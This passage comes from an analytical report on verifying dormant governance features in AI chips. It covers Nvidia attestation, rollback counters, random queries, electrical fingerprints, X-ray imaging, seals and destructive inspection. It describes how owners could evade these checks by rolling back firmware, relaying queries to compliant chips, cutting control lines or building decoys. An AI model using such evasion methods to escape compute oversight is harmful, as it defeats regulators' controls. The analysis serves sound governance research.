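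The 2026 flaw lets someone with physical access to the phone run unsigned software. It does not directly affect the Secure Enclave, a separate part of the chip that protects keys, but it makes attacks on that part easier. Apple's chips from the A14 onwards are not affected, but the company cannot fix the flaw in older phones.

The Xbox One has the best record of these devices. Microsoft launched it in November 2013, and the first successful attack on its boot ROM became public only in 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that the attack works only on the original model and requires physical changes to each console. Attacking many consoles this way would therefore be slow.

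Keys have also leaked. On 31 December 2025, about five years after the PlayStation 5's launch, somebody posted what appeared to be the console's permanent start-up keys. According to Notebookcheck, the leak made future attacks easier but did not unlock the console by itself. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* reported that Sony could replace the keys only in chips it had not yet made.

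Each of these periods ends when someone published the flaw or the keys, but others may have known earlier. Several people had independently found the Switch flaw before it became public, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Unpatchable hardware exploit leaves Nintendo facing security nightmare*. The restrictions may therefore have held for less time than the dates suggest. Even going by those dates, neither the mining limiter nor the Switch's restrictions would have lasted through a four-year rollout.

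### How far the comparison holds

All of these restrictions were switched on, which helped the manufacturers find faults. Two technology sites discovered Nvidia's faulty driver because their cards were mining at full speed. If a routine update had left out the code for a dormant throttle, no chip would have run any faster, and the mistake could have gone unnoticed until activation. Once researchers found the Switch flaw, Nintendo knew what to fix in newly made consoles. A dormant feature would get much less of this feedback, so it could reach activation with faults that an active feature would have shown in its first few months.

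The lack of feedback is also a problem for the owner. A miner could see at once whether a method worked, but an owner who tampers with a dormant throttle may be unable to test the result without a signed activation command, and might discover only at activation that the chips still slow down. This uncertainty is greater for an owner who relies on an imitation than for one who has destroyed the throttle.

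Attacks would probably also be publicized less. The people who broke the Switch's security notified Nintendo and Nvidia roughly three months before publishing. A company or state that had found a way around a governance feature would want to keep it secret, so a regulator might learn less about attackers' methods than Nintendo did, even if it faced fewer attackers.

A regulator can also tolerate some failures that would worry a console maker. If its goal is to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, an attack like the one on the Xbox One might be acceptable, because the owner would have to repeat it on every chip. Flaws like those in the Switch and the iPhone would be much more serious.

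The biggest advantage for a regulator is that data-centre chips have fewer owners than games consoles, and most are easier to identify. Nintendo could not have inspected millions of homes, but large companies own most AI chips, as Petrie notes, and a regulator can inspect their data centres and fine them. However, some of the owners most likely to tamper are harder to identify. Mulligan reports that smugglers often buy through shell companies, and that estimates of how many chips they took into China in 2024 range from tens of thousands to one million.

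## Can a chip prove remotely that its governance firmware is still in place?

Several AI chips already support remote attestation, which lets a verifier check what firmware a chip is running without visiting the data centre. The signed reports can be good evidence that a dormant feature's code is still on the chip, but they are much weaker evidence about the feature's circuitry. Nvidia's reports also do not yet cover everything a regulator would need to know.

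### How Nvidia's attestation works

Nvidia built attestation into the H100 and later data-centre GPUs as part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company running the server. Attestation lets the customer check that the GPU is genuine and has the right firmware before sending it anything secret. A regulator would want to check much the same things about an owner's GPU. Nvidia has left many details undocumented, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process from patents, public code and tests on H100s.

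The process starts in the factory, where Nvidia burns a different secret key into the fuses of each GPU. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed file that identifies the holder of that key as a genuine Nvidia GPU.

When the GPU starts up, it runs its boot ROM, checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware and measures that firmware by computing a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. The GPU combines such measurements with its fused secret to create a second key, the attestation key, so different firmware at this stage would produce a different key. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware then prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

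The verifier begins a check by sending the GPU a new random number. The GPU returns a report containing that number and 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or part of the configuration. It signs the report with the attestation key. The owner cannot reuse an old report, because it would contain the wrong number. The owner's computer passes the messages along but cannot alter the report without invalidating the signature.

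The verifier then follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and checks with an Nvidia service that none of the certificates has been revoked. Finally, it compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version of the driver and firmware. If any hash does not match, the GPU fails the check.

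All of this relies on Nvidia. The security firm Census Labs evaluated Intel's and Nvidia's attestation and found that the core steps worked, but outsiders could not independently verify the firmware on which everything else depends. That may be acceptable to the US government, but a rival state might not trust an American chip designer to supply the reference values. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could create reference values together by emulating a correct start-up on a computer that keeps the owner's code private. They also think it may be possible to transfer the authority to approve firmware from the manufacturer to the verifier.

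Attestation also depends on secure boot, which some GPUs lack. According to *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025), Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in mobile devices, load firmware without checking its signature. Hasan proposes a fix that checks the signature and version, then locks the memory so that nobody can replace the firmware between the check and its use. Hasan has tested this fix only in emulation.

### An exchange with an idle licensing module

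Suppose a regulator wants to check chip 4,471, one of 10,000 that an owner has registered. Its licensing module is switched off. Firmware version 7 contains the licensing code, and version 6 was the last release without it. The table's values are invented, but its last column compares them with what Nvidia's attestation covers now.

| Field | Value in the report | Value the regulator expects | Covered by Nvidia's attestation? |
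|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | The number just sent | The same number | Yes |
| Chip identity | 4,471 | A chip on the register | Yes |
| Secure boot and debugging access | On; off | On; off | Yes |
| Firmware hash | Hash of version 7 | Reference value for version 7 | Yes, for Nvidia's current firmware |
| Rollback counter | 7 | 7 or higher | Not listed |
| Module state | Idle, with the regulator's key and no licences used | The same | No |

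The last column draws on Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists 31 results that the company's software can return about a GPU. These include the driver and firmware versions but not a rollback counter. The counter might still affect one of the 64 hashed records, but a regulator would want to see the counter's value itself.

The report has to include the module's state because settings can change while the code stays the same. In Petrie's licensing design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so any change to it would change the firmware hash. If a design stored the key outside the firmware, the report would have to cover it separately. The number of licences used is also useful to report, because it should be zero before activation and a higher number could mean that somebody had leaked the regulator's signing key.

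If chip 4,471 returned the hash of version 6, its report would carry a valid signature, and the firmware would be genuine but lack the licensing code. The regulator could not tell from attestation alone whether the owner had removed the code or had never installed the update.

Some attestation failures are false alarms. Nvidia can repair certain H100-generation GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements. Nvidia warned in an advisory that older drivers did not recognise the change, so repaired GPUs could fail attestation without any tampering. If repairs like this affected 1% of the fleet in the example, the regulator would have 100 failures to explain. It would need repair records from the manufacturer, because an owner who had tampered with chips might also blame a repair.

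A report can also be missing for an innocent reason, such as an outage. Intel warns that its service for checking processors and Nvidia GPUs together returns no result if Nvidia's verification service is unavailable. A regulator would need to distinguish such outages from an owner's refusal to answer.

### Why the rollback counter must be in the report

Secure boot accepts any firmware with a valid signature, including old releases. Rollback protection can block old releases with a counter that only goes up. Each release has a version number, and the chip will not load a release whose number is lower than the counter. Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists this protection as a feature.

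Installing new firmware does not necessarily raise the counter. Suppose chip 4,471 is running version 7 but its counter is still at 6. If the report left out the counter, the chip would pass every check in the table. The owner could then restart it with version 6, which the manufacturer signed years ago, and the licensing code would be gone. If the counter were at 7, the chip could never run version 6 again.

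This matters even more for a dormant feature than for an active one. An owner has little reason to go back to version 6 while licensing is off, so years of good reports may show only that nobody has wanted to. The regulator needs to know whether the owner could go back on the day of the activation order, and the firmware hash doesn't show this.

Petrie recommends that manufacturers raise the counter in the factory on new chips and that owners raise it on older chips when they install the update. The regulator should then confirm the new value through attestation. If current attestation reports do not include the counter, Petrie hopes manufacturers could add it as another field. That looks like a small change compared with adding new circuitry, and it would be useful well before any government decides whether to activate the governance features.

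After raising the counter, honest owners can no longer return to the old version if the new one turns out to be faulty, so a regulator could reasonably allow a trial period of perhaps 30 days before requiring them to raise it. The counter also doesn't protect against flaws in version 7 until the manufacturer releases a corrected version 8 and somebody raises the counter again.

### Showing that the firmware stayed in place between checks

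*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. If a chip restarts between checks on 1 March and 1 April, those checks therefore reveal little about what it ran on 15 March.

Running different firmware while the feature is off doesn't make the chip compute faster, but an owner might still do it to test a way around the feature, or to change stored settings and look for keys. The owner might then restore the approved version before the next check. Baker and colleagues list four main ways to show that firmware has been present continuously.

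**Secure boot that nobody can switch off.** Hardware often lets its owner disable secure boot. Baker and colleagues count this as tampering if the verifier relies on secure boot, and suggest a firmware update that removes the option. If the update works, the chip can run only approved firmware from then on, which is the strongest assurance any of the four methods offers. It is also cheap, although owners would lose some freedom to diagnose faults or run their own firmware. However, it is hard to make secure, and manufacturers' previous attempts have left exploitable flaws.

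A counter on the chip would go up with every clock cycle that the chip ran without properly signed firmware. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, an hour would add 5.4 trillion. The counter has to be large enough not to run out and return to zero, which would take about three seconds with 32 bits and about 390 years with 64 bits.

The counter would leave a record for the next check if an owner ran other firmware, but it would not prevent this. It would probably require new silicon, so it would not help with chips already sold. It would also need secure memory that the chip can update constantly, which rules out one-time fuses. A simpler version might burn one fuse each time the chip started without approved firmware. The verifier would then know how often this had happened, but not how long the chip had run that way.

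A verifier can ask the chip for a report at unpredictable times and set a deadline too short for the owner to reload the approved firmware. If reloading takes two minutes and the deadline is one second, a chip running something else will miss it. Each reply shows what the chip was running at that moment, and a long series of on-time replies makes it unlikely that the chip ran other firmware for long periods in between.

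Short interruptions are harder to catch. If each chip receives one query a day on average, a chip that runs other firmware for an hour has a 96% chance of receiving no query in that time. Over three days, the chance falls to 5%. If an owner ran other firmware on 100 chips for an hour each, the chance of avoiding every query would be less than 2%.

Queries need no new hardware if the chip can answer fast enough, but they need a reliable connection. The deadline would have to apply only to the chip's own reply, because the online services that check certificates can be slow. Intel notes that a long delay may cause the random number to expire before attestation is complete.

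An electricity meter outside the chip can show that the chip has been running continuously, because a restart should appear as a drop in power. The meter cannot identify the firmware, but if the firmware cannot change without a reset, and the chip has not reset since its last valid report, the chip should still be running the same firmware. Baker and colleagues also describe a way to detect restarts without sensors, in which the firmware keeps its running time, or a password from the verifier, in memory that a restart would erase.

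Sensors can be expensive to install at scale, because accurate monitoring might need one for every chip. A single meter for a whole rack would cost less but could miss one chip restarting. Data-centre operators also restart chips for ordinary maintenance, and each restart would require a new attestation check.

### Sites without an internet connection

Of the four methods, only randomly timed queries clearly fail at an air-gapped site (one the operator keeps disconnected from outside networks). The verifier could place its own device inside the site to send queries and store the replies, but the owner would have to accept the device and the verifier would have to protect it from tampering.

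The other three methods can work without a live connection. Staff can carry in the update that locks secure boot. The counter keeps its value until somebody reads it, and inspectors can collect sensor records when they visit. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such monitoring devices offline in many cases, so that owners don't have to fear spying or sabotage.

Ordinary attestation can also work at these sites, but more slowly. Petrie suggests that owners of air-gapped chips could send licence requests by email, and attestation could work similarly. The regulator would issue a random number, and an employee at the site would enter it and email back the signed report the next day. The regulator would know that the chip produced the report after receiving the number, but could not use the delay to judge where the chip was or whether it had just restarted.

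While the feature is dormant, locked secure boot and an attested rollback counter seem more valuable than frequent queries because they limit what the owner can do once activation is ordered. Random queries would become more useful after activation, when the owner would benefit from every hour the feature was missing.

### What a valid report can miss

The chip itself produces the evidence about its firmware. In Nvidia's design, each stage of the start-up process checks a later one, so altered firmware should change a measurement, but no earlier stage checks the first one. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious firmware might hide its own properties from attestation, and say that a verifier may need to physically examine the memory holding the earliest firmware. A boot ROM flaw like those in the Nintendo Switch and the iPhone could have a similar effect, because an owner who controlled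 the start of the process might be able to falsify the later measurements.

A stolen key makes a chip's reports worthless, and revoking its certificate helps only once somebody discovers the theft. Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia designed its protections for an attacker who can reinstall firmware, intercept data on its way to the GPU, or remove the GPU from the server. The protections do not cover someone who opens the chip package and probes the circuits inside. Gu and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip, though an owner with thousands of chips could sacrifice some.

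In October 2025, researchers announced a physical attack that defeated confidential computing on current Intel and AMD server processors and broke Nvidia's GPU attestation, SecurityWeek reported. Intel (*TEE.fail*, 2025) and AMD (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) replied that such attacks were out of scope, and AMD said it planned no fixes. That December, AMD did release fixes for a different flaw that required physical access to exploit, although it considered that flaw out of scope too (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

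The vendors' position makes sense for their usual customers, who rent computing from a company that has little reason to attack its own servers. It is a serious problem for governance because the chip's owner is the likely attacker. Software flaws are also common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware.

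Even if the keys and firmware are secure, a hash shows only that the code is present. If an owner had cut the line between a chip's licensing module and its throttle, the hash would still match and the module would still report that it was idle. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that a verifier would have to distinguish real security circuitry from a decoy.

Some features also depend on hardware outside the GPU. A limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed might rely on settings in the switches that connect them. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that on Nvidia's B300 systems, a customer's attestation evidence cannot yet cover the switches' routing tables or management software. Every GPU could therefore pass its check even if the limit was set incorrectly in the switches.

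### Did the report come from the right chip?

A valid report shows that a genuine chip answered, but that chip might not be the one running the workload. An owner could keep 10,000 registered chips intact to answer queries while training models on unregistered ones. An inspector checking one server might receive a reply from a chip in another building. Requiring a separate report from every registered chip prevents one intact chip from answering for the others, unless someone has copied the other chips' keys, but it does not reveal unregistered chips.

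Physical differences between chips could provide a second way to check a chip's identity. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each processing unit on a GPU takes to reach different regions of memory, which produces a map of small delays that depends on the chip's physical layout. A verifier could record this map when the manufacturer sells the chip and compare it with later measurements.

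The map was very stable during six hours at full load on an Nvidia RTX 5090. The typical variation for a processing unit was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay. The method also distinguished that GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy. However, these are different products, and a regulator would mainly need to tell apart thousands of chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that same-model chips can be distinguished.

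Timing can also reveal what kind of GPU is answering. The older V100 showed no division in its memory system. The H200 had two groups of 66 processing units, with a 31-cycle delay to reach the other group's memory. The B200, which consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, had two groups of 74 and a 30-cycle delay. An owner who answered with a different GPU model would have to imitate the expected model's pattern.

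This evidence does not depend on Nvidia's keys, so it could help if somebody had copied one. A machine using the copied key would have a different map from the original chip. Alpay and Alpay argue that the map also exposes relaying, in which an owner forwards the query to a compliant chip elsewhere.

That argument is weaker if the owner is hostile. The measuring program runs on the owner's machine, so an owner who knew the original map might be able to return a copy of it. Alpay and Alpay designed the method for customers checking a rented GPU, and they accept that it is not tamper-proof and does not establish whether the firmware is intact. It would be most useful for inexpensively catching careless substitutions.

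### Which of the four claims attestation supports

Attestation is best at showing that a dormant feature is present, but how well it does this depends on the feature's form. If the code is installed and idle, a matching hash is strong evidence that it is still there, as long as the keys and the start-up process are secure. If the manufacturer plans to send the code later, there is nothing to hash yet, so the attestation report can only show that the chip has its current approved firmware and that secure boot is on. If the feature is dedicated circuitry, the report covers the firmware that controls the circuits but not the circuits themselves.

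Remote attestation provides almost no evidence that the governance firmware is still connected to the hardware it controls, since cutting a control line may not change anything in the attestation report. It does help show that the software works. If a chip has exactly the same code as chips the verifier has already tested, the code should make the same decisions about a genuine or forged licence. However, the meter and throttle on that particular chip could still be faulty.

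Attestation also tests a small part of readiness. If 9,800 of the 10,000 chips answer within a day, the regulator knows it can reach 98% of them, and it could probably send an activation order by the same route. It would not know whether its signing key still worked or whether any of the chips would slow down in response.

Attestation needs no site visit, so a regulator could run it on every connected chip. Nvidia advertises its attestation service for anything "from a single GPU to a global fleet". The obvious chips to inspect physically would be those that fail or stop responding, along with a random sample of those that pass.

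## Can the circuitry be checked without switching it on?

Remote attestation covers a chip's firmware, so a verifier needs separate evidence about the circuits, especially about whether the licence lock still controls the throttle. If the lock's design were published, anyone could vet it, but Baker and colleagues note that the verifier would still have to confirm that the lock is a working part of the chip and not a decoy.

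A manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain, could turn a lock into a decoy by leaving the control line out of every chip of a model, or an owner could do it by cutting the line on chips already bought. Ansari thinks it is economically implausible even for a state to edit thousands of chips one by one, and considers a change during design or manufacture more serious because it would affect a whole production run. Most research on checking circuits is about finding "hardware Trojans", malicious circuits added before a chip is sold. An owner who cuts a line adds no circuitry, so methods that find Trojans may not find the cut.

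The table lists the main methods, from least to most intrusive. None of them shows readiness, because none involves sending an order.

| Method | Claim it can support | Does the chip survive? | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-test | Function | Yes | Something other than the real circuit gives the right answers |
| Electrical fingerprint | Presence, perhaps connection | Yes | Ageing, temperature and manufacturing variation |
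| Infrared imaging | Presence | Yes | Too coarse to show single gates or wires |
| High-resolution X-ray imaging | Presence and connection | Uncertain, because of radiation | Covers only a tiny part of the chip |
| Seals and enclosures | Presence and connection, if somebody confirmed both before sealing | Yes | The chip was already altered, or a repair broke the seal |
| Removing and scanning layers | Presence and connection | No | Similar-looking components, dust, and differences between chips |

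### Self-tests

Manufacturers build self-test circuitry into chips to find defects. It feeds a pattern into part of the chip and checks the result. A known-answer test is similar, except that the verifier supplies the input and already knows the correct output. For a licence lock, the verifier could send a valid test licence, a forged one and one that has already been used, and see which the lock accepts. The test is cheap enough to repeat on every chip, and it would catch many ordinary faults.

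A self-test is less reliable against tampering. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, warns that extra circuitry could spoof a self-test by giving the correct answers. A licence lock is especially easy to imitate because it checks signatures with a public key. Other circuits or firmware could use the same key to work out the right answer, even for a licence they had never seen. The lock could sign its answers with a private key, but this would show only that the lock works, not that it controls anything.

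Huang suggests a test that is harder to imitate. The chip would combine data from its normal operation with the self-test results in a single checksum, so an imitation would have to reproduce that data too. Including more data would force the imitation to use more circuitry, until the circuitry was large enough to see in an image. By Huang's rough calculation, a few bits of data would be enough on a 28-nanometre chip, but chips with smaller features would need more.

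A self-test could also give some evidence that the control line reaches the throttle if the designer added a return wire from the throttle's end of the line. A test signal could then travel down the line and back while the throttle stayed open. The designer would have to include the wire from the start, and the test would not show that the throttle itself works. Checking that would require briefly switching the feature on.

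### Electrical fingerprints

All the circuits on a chip draw current from a shared network of power wiring. Adding, removing or rerouting a circuit slightly changes the network's impedance, which is how strongly it opposes an alternating current at a given frequency. The impedance changes even if the altered circuit is idle, so measuring it is a suitable way to check dormant features for tampering.

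Measuring ordinary power consumption is less suitable because an idle circuit draws very little. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) explains that noise and manufacturing variation can hide such small differences. Researchers have detected dormant alterations from the small current that leaks through idle gates, but according to *PATCH-FFT* (2026), those methods needed simulations, special sensors or probes, or statistics from trusted chips.

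In *ChipletQuake*, Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025) tested whether one part of a processor could detect physical changes in its neighbours. They used a high-end AMD FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange by loading a new configuration. Its three programmable pieces of silicon, called chiplets, share a power network and sit on an interposer, a base that carries the wiring between them.

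One chiplet acted as the verifier and had an array of monitoring blocks (32 in the layout shown), each with an actuator and a sensor. The actuator draws current at a chosen frequency, which makes the voltage on the shared network fluctuate. The sensor measures the fluctuation by timing a signal along a chain of gates, because the signal's speed depends on the voltage. Repeating this at many frequencies gives a profile of the network and everything attached to it, including idle circuits.

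The verifier compares the profile with one recorded when the chip was known to be genuine. It chooses a random combination of actuators, sensors and frequencies for each check, so nobody can reuse an old answer. However, it needs a stored profile for every combination it might choose.

Monfared and colleagues first recorded profiles for three very different designs on a neighbouring chiplet: an encryption circuit, a signal-processing circuit and a small neural network. They then tried smaller changes:

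- They changed the number of interposer wires in use between two chiplets from 129 to 133, while the circuit's logic stayed the same.
- They rerouted a circuit on a more distant chiplet without changing what it did.
- They added a Trojan to an encryption circuit. This Trojan, from a public collection, leaks the secret key through the chip's power consumption.

Monfared and colleagues took 500 or 1,000 recordings of each version and compared them with a t-test, a standard check of whether two sets of measurements have different averages. A score above 4.5 or below −4.5 counted as a difference. If only random noise separated the two sets, a score that extreme would occur less than once in 100,000 comparisons. They report that the method detected the Trojan and the interposer change. When they compared two sets of recordings from the unaltered encryption circuit, the score stayed within the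 threshold. A second measure, which compares the whole spread of the readings, also separated the Trojan from the original by a large margin.

The interposer test comes closest to checking for a cut control line, because the two versions differed by only four wires. But wires between chiplets are much larger than a control line inside a GPU.

Monfared and colleagues also worked under favourable conditions. They altered the circuits by reprogramming the FPGA, so they did not face differences between chips or years of wear. They did not report error rates or test whether a profile from one board would work on another. With enough recordings, a t-test will flag any steady difference, including a harmless one caused by a warmer room.

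A data-centre GPU would be much harder to check. Its circuits are permanent, so the verifier could not load the monitoring blocks and the manufacturer would have to build them in. The altered part would also be a tiny fraction of the chip. Ansari's proposed licence-checking block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion, or two million times as many. ChipletQuake is good evidence that idle circuits leave a measurable trace, but it does not show that a verifier could find one cut line in an H100.

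### Which chip is the reference?

A fingerprint is useful only if the verifier has a trusted one to compare it with. If the manufacturer supplies the reference chip, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. A verifier who does not trust the manufacturer could choose chips at random from the production line, take some apart to check them against the design, and keep the rest under a seal that both sides can inspect.

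Manufacturing variation makes even genuine chips of the same model differ slightly. A verifier can sometimes distinguish these differences from tampering. *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, a University of Waterloo thesis, used a network of on-chip sensors at 28 nanometres and correctly classified every device as having a Trojan or not. The thesis tested only one benchmark Trojan, so the result may not extend to smaller changes.

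Another option is to record each chip's fingerprint at the factory and compare the chip with its own record later. This keeps differences between chips from affecting the comparison and is well suited to detecting tampering by owners, but a chip that left the factory with a decoy would still match its record.

Ageing is a problem for both delay sensors and impedance measurements. *NonSense* (2026) found that readings from delay sensors of the kind used in ChipletQuake drift with age, mostly early in the chip's life. A threshold set on a new chip could therefore become unreliable quite soon. Temperature also affected the readings, and sensors in different places responded differently. In *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023), researchers put microcontrollers through 216 hours of accelerated ageing and compared their electrical signatures with those of genuine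 samples. They reloaded the reference firmware before measuring, because firmware can also change the impedance.

For a feature that may stay dormant for four years, it would make sense for the verifier to record the fingerprint after the chip has run for a few weeks rather than when it is new. The verifier could also run some reference chips under a similar load so that they age at a similar rate. It should take every measurement at the same temperature and with the same firmware.

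Methods that need no reference chip exist, but they do not yet solve this problem. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) looked for unusual patterns in a chip's electromagnetic emissions. It detected four Trojans in encryption circuits, but only once they were active. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) tested circuit boards rather than chips, comparing them with simulations instead of a trusted original. It usually identified how many capacitors a board had, but a board with seven matched the simulation of five more closely than that of seven. Accurate simulation is difficult partly because even the companies selling the components may not know their exact electrical values. A GPU would be far harder to simulate accurately.

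### Looking inside an intact chip

Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a camera can photograph a chip's circuits through its back while the chip is still on its board. Huang did this with ordinary digital cameras after removing their infrared-blocking filters. The method works only if the packaging leaves the back of the silicon exposed, and on a data-centre GPU somebody would first have to remove the heat sink.

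Huang could identify and count large blocks such as memory, but the finest visible detail was about one micron, which is larger than a logic gate on a modern chip. Advanced chips have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* (2024). At that density, a licence lock with 40,000 transistors would be about 20 microns wide, or 18 pixels in Huang's sharpest image. An inspector might be able to spot a block of the right size but could not see whether its control line was intact. The image would be most useful alongside a self-test, because it could rule out an imitation that needed a lot of extra circuitry.

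Ordinary X-rays show the size of the chip inside its package but little of its circuitry. A method called ptychography shows much more. Researchers move the sample through an X-ray beam so that the illuminated spots overlap, record how each spot scatters the beam, and combine the patterns by computer into a three-dimensional image. In 2024, the Swiss team behind the method imaged a commercial chip made with a 7-nanometre process at a resolution of 4 nanometres, which is probably fine enough to follow a control line.

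The method is slow, however. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data for the image took 40 hours. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, the team's own paper, gives a rate of 14,000 resolution elements per second, which covers a cube about 5 microns wide in 40 hours. If the circuit layers were 5 microns deep, a licence lock 20 microns square would take 16 such scans, or almost a month. An upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory cut each scan to an hour and the whole lock to 16 hours. The control line might extend well beyond the lock, which would require further scans.

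The X-ray source is a synchrotron, a machine the size of a large building, and only a few exist. The chip would have to travel there and back, which would give someone a chance to swap or alter it. Smaller laboratory machines are improving, but *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) states that synchrotrons will always be faster and sharper.

It is also unclear whether the chip could go back into service. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) call the method non-destructive in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, but they are also looking for ways to reduce radiation damage. *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025), a study of an iPhone chip, classed even a more conventional X-ray scan as destructive because of the radiation. A verifier should probably plan to replace any chip it scans this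 way.

### Seals and repeat inspections

A seal shows whether anyone has opened something since the last inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, relies heavily on seals. Its inspectors can measure nuclear material, seal the container, and check the seal on later visits instead of measuring again. The seal does not need to be strong, because its purpose is to make any opening obvious.

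Ansari argues that AI chips should meet the same standard, so that if a state attacks its own chips, the attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. Of the mechanisms Ansari rates, physical inspection is one of the few that governments could use now. Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident enclosures for monitoring devices attached to AI chips, with routine inspections of a random sample. The same approach could work for servers. A tamper-evident enclosure only has to record that it was opened, though an enclosure could also react, for example by erasing keys.

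An electrical measurement shows a chip's condition on the day it is taken, while an intact seal indicates that nobody has tampered with the chip since the previous visit. Visits can be fairly infrequent while the feature is dormant, because an owner who cuts a control line in January gains nothing if an inspector finds the broken seal in November, before activation. The verifier would want one more round of inspections before activation, early enough to replace any altered chips.

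The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails partly because servers need repairs, whereas some nuclear containers can stay closed for years. If an owner has 10,000 chips in 1,250 sealed servers and technicians open 10% of the servers each year, they would break 125 seals a year for legitimate reasons. An owner who wanted to tamper with the chips could do it during one of these repairs. An inspector would have to attend each repair, watch it through a tamper-evident camera, or check the chips again afterwards.

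Chips are difficult to recheck after a seal breaks. If a seal on nuclear material breaks, inspectors can measure the material's radiation and weight. They have no comparably quick way to confirm that a control line inside a chip is intact, so they might have to replace the chip or accept some doubt.

The seal also preserves whatever was there when the inspector applied it, including a decoy. Sealing the server would work best soon after manufacture, when the chips matched a sample the verifier had already examined. Sealing chips that had spent three years with their owner would show much less. A seal cannot stop changes that arrive over the network, so attestation would still have to cover the firmware.

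Inspectors would have many servers to seal. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone, which would fill about 500,000 eight-chip servers. Inspectors could seal whole racks instead, but each repair would then break the seal on more chips.

### Taking a sample apart

The most direct way to check whether the circuitry is connected is to remove a chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with a scanning electron microscope. Chip companies already do this to investigate failures and patent disputes. The process destroys the chip, so a verifier can only examine a random sample and infer the condition of the rest.

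Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested how well this works on four chips made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. For each chip, a "red team" created ten mismatches between the silicon and the design file. Some were added logic cells, the small building blocks of a circuit, and others were cells replaced by a different type. A "blue team" then removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the bottom layer and used software to compare the images with the design.

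The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest cells. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, including 360 false alarms on the 28-nanometre chip. Dust or debris caused many of them. Puschner and colleagues expect better microscopes and software to improve the results. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), which used the same published images, found that some substitute cells look too similar to the originals for this kind of inspection to detect, and that imaging a whole chip in enough detail to reveal them would be expensive.

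Time is a bigger obstacle for an AI chip. Photographing just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took about 36 hours. An H100 covers about 800 square millimetres, so at that rate one microscope would need more than three years to photograph a single layer. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and their smaller features would need more detailed images.

Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the relevant components. At the 28-nanometre rate, scanning a 40,000-transistor licence lock would take about a minute per layer, though preparing the sample would take much longer. If the lock had about 10,000 logic cells, the same false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms, few enough for a person to examine. The inspector would also have to trace the control line to the throttle, probably through several layers.

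Another suggestion is to examine the layers in parallel, using a separate copy of the chip for each. For 100 layers and chips worth $36,000 each, that would destroy $3.6 million of hardware. This could reveal a decoy that the manufacturer built into every chip. It would work poorly against an owner who had altered only some chips, because the cut might be on layer 40 of a chip that the inspector used to examine layer 12. To find that kind of tampering, the inspector would have to examine every relevant layer of each sampled chip.

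If the verifier distrusts the designer, more checks are needed even if the chip perfectly matches its design file. The verifier would also have to confirm that the layout corresponds to the circuit the designer describes, and that this circuit contains no hidden way to bypass the lock.

### What an inspector would learn

The methods that best show whether the circuitry is connected also reveal the most about the chip, while self-tests reveal very little. An electrical fingerprint does not show the layout, but Monfared and colleagues warn that their technique might also let someone spy on a neighbouring chiplet while that chiplet is running. Owners would therefore want assurance that nobody could use the sensors while the chip was handling their data.

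Scanned layers show the chip's design, which is among a manufacturer's most valuable secrets. They also show where the lock and its control line are, so a leak could help an owner tamper with them. Site visits could similarly expose confidential equipment to inspectors. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear arms control has dealt with this problem for decades, partly by having the inspected side escort inspectors at all times.

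The two sides could limit what the verifier learns by comparing the scans with the design on a computer that reports only whether they match. Both sides would have to trust that computer, which raises some of the same problems on a smaller scale. Baker and colleagues note that disclosure might harm manufacturers less than it seems, because others have reportedly already stolen many leading chip designs.

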